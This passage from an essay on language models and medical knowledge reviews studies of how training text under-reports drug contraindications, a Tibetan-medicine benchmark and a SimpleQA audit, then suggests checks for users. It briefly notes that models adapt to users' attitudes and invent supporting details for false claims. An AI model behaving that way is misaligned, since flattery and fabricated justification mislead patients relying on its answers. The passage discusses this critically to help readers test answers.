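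In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) took three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from a medical database. They checked whether the drug's Wikipedia article or 40 research abstracts named each condition. Half of the abstracts came from a search for treatment and half from a search for harms, so the search shouldn't have favoured benefits.

| Text searched | Indications named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
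|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| Research abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Both combined | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |

The odds ratio compares each drug with itself, so that the longer articles about famous drugs don't distort the result. For a single drug it is

(indications named × contraindications missing) / (indications missing × contraindications named)

If the text names two of a drug's three indications and one of its three contraindications, the ratio is (2 × 2) / (1 × 1) = 4. The figures in the table pool this comparison across all the drugs. A value of 1 means the text covers indications and contraindications equally, and FDA drug labels came close to 1.

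Rayeed and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5 models on five-option questions about such facts, without giving them any text to consult. Accuracy on indications rose by 18.3 percentage points from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter one, but accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0 points and stayed near the 20% expected from guessing. When given a passage stating the contraindication, the models used it as well as they used passages about benefits. Using FDA labels to answer safety questions raised accuracy by 15.8 points where the label contained the fact.

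The results fit the explanation that models have learned less about contraindications because their training text covers them less. But Wikipedia and 40 abstracts per drug are only a sample of what a model might have been trained on, and the matching was strict, so a warning about "liver disease" didn't count as a warning about cirrhosis. Models can also infer many of a drug's uses from the ending of its name, but the ending may be less useful for inferring contraindications. The models tested were small by current standards, and larger ones may have learned more of these facts.

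Gaps in published sources limit how much reading a model's hidden states more accurately could help. A model that has learned to give more weight to medical journals still can't supply a warning that the journals rarely print. Its answer may mislead a patient without stating anything false, because it lists what the drug treats but omits who should avoid it.

### Whose knowledge counts as expert

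So far, "expert" has mostly meant biomedical or scientific, and "folk" has meant what everyone else believes. Critics say these labels also reflect which institutions have the most influence. Tibetan medicine, for example, has foundational texts, licensed physicians and a detailed theory based on three humours. If expert knowledge means claims backed by the methods and agreement of a specialist field, Tibetan medicine's practitioners can argue that they have it.

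*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Tibetan medicine. Each multiple-choice question had one answer that was correct within the tradition and three wrong ones: one that misapplied a Tibetan concept, one from traditional Chinese medicine and one from biomedicine. Without a worked example, the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 60.55% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 40.61%, compared with 25% for guessing.

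The researchers conclude that models tend to replace Tibetan reasoning with that of the other two systems. They measure this drift, apart from a small correction for zero counts, as

drift = log[(Chinese answers + biomedical answers) / wrong Tibetan answers]

Each question had two outside answers and only one wrong Tibetan answer, so a model that chose among the wrong answers at random would score about log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Only a score well above that would be good evidence of drift towards outside systems, but the paper treats any value above zero as drift.

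The answer key follows the *Four Tantras*, the foundational text of Tibetan medicine. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce the tradition's reasoning, not that the treatments work.

A model could also score well on a test of general factuality such as SimpleQA and still know little about how people in the Global South understand health or history. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI uses to measure factual accuracy. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited it in *Whose Facts Count?* and found 128 questions about Colombia, 117 of which ask when a municipality was founded. They traced these to a single contributor. Excluding Colombia, only 5.41% of the questions concern the Global South.

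Their claim that every question requires English-language archives is less well supported, because all the questions scored 1 on the relevant scale, which the researchers define as "Primarily English; alternatives exist". The claim would need scores of 2, which mean that only English archives could supply the answer.

One reply to the objection is that anyone can test whether a treatment works, whichever tradition it comes from. A Tibetan physician is the right expert to check whether the *Four Tantras* recommend a remedy for joint pain, but a well-run trial can support or refute the claim that the remedy relieves joint pain better than a placebo. A model should be able to accept the first claim and reject the second, just as it should be able to report a user's false belief without endorsing it.

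Clinical trials can't settle every question about traditional remedies, because someone has to fund them and choose which outcomes matter, and many remedies have never had one. The right answer about an untested remedy is that nobody knows whether it works, so calling it a myth is a mistake. A probe trained to treat every untested remedy as false would learn what biomedicine accepts rather than what is true.

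### Checks that follow from the evidence

A user can ask the same question in everyday and technical terms, such as "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" and "Does habitual knuckle cracking raise the risk of hand osteoarthritis?" Using a new conversation for each version keeps the first answer from influencing the second. If the answers conflict, the model may have learned different information under the two names, or the names may differ slightly in meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned a popular falsehood under both names will repeat it in both answers. Clinical wording can also produce answers that give treatment options with fewer warnings, as in *Curbside Chatbots*, so the more technical answer isn't necessarily safer for a patient.

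It also helps to ask a neutral question, such as "Does this cause that?", without including what the user fears, doubts or has heard. This avoids errors that arise when a model accepts a false premise or adapts to the user's attitude, but it can't correct a falsehood the model has learned. It also depends on the user noticing the premise, and a parent who has never doubted the link with arthritis won't think to leave it out. Asking the model to check the question's assumptions first may help, but the similar procedure that Guo and colleagues tested still missed many false premises. The answer to an open question can also omit something the model would mention if asked directly, so it helps to ask separately about treatments, risks and who should avoid each treatment.

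The most useful check is to ask the model for its sources and look them up. The model's own explanation of why an answer is right is weak evidence, because models can invent supporting details for false claims they have learned. Looking up a source shows whether it exists, whether it supports the answer and how strong its evidence is. For example, the survey of knuckle cracking and arthritis by deWeber and colleagues supports "studies haven't found a link" better than "it is perfectly safe".

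Readers can't tell from a source alone what it leaves out. An official drug label is a better place to look for contraindications than an encyclopedia article, but if a condition isn't listed on the label, the drug may still be unsafe for people who have it.
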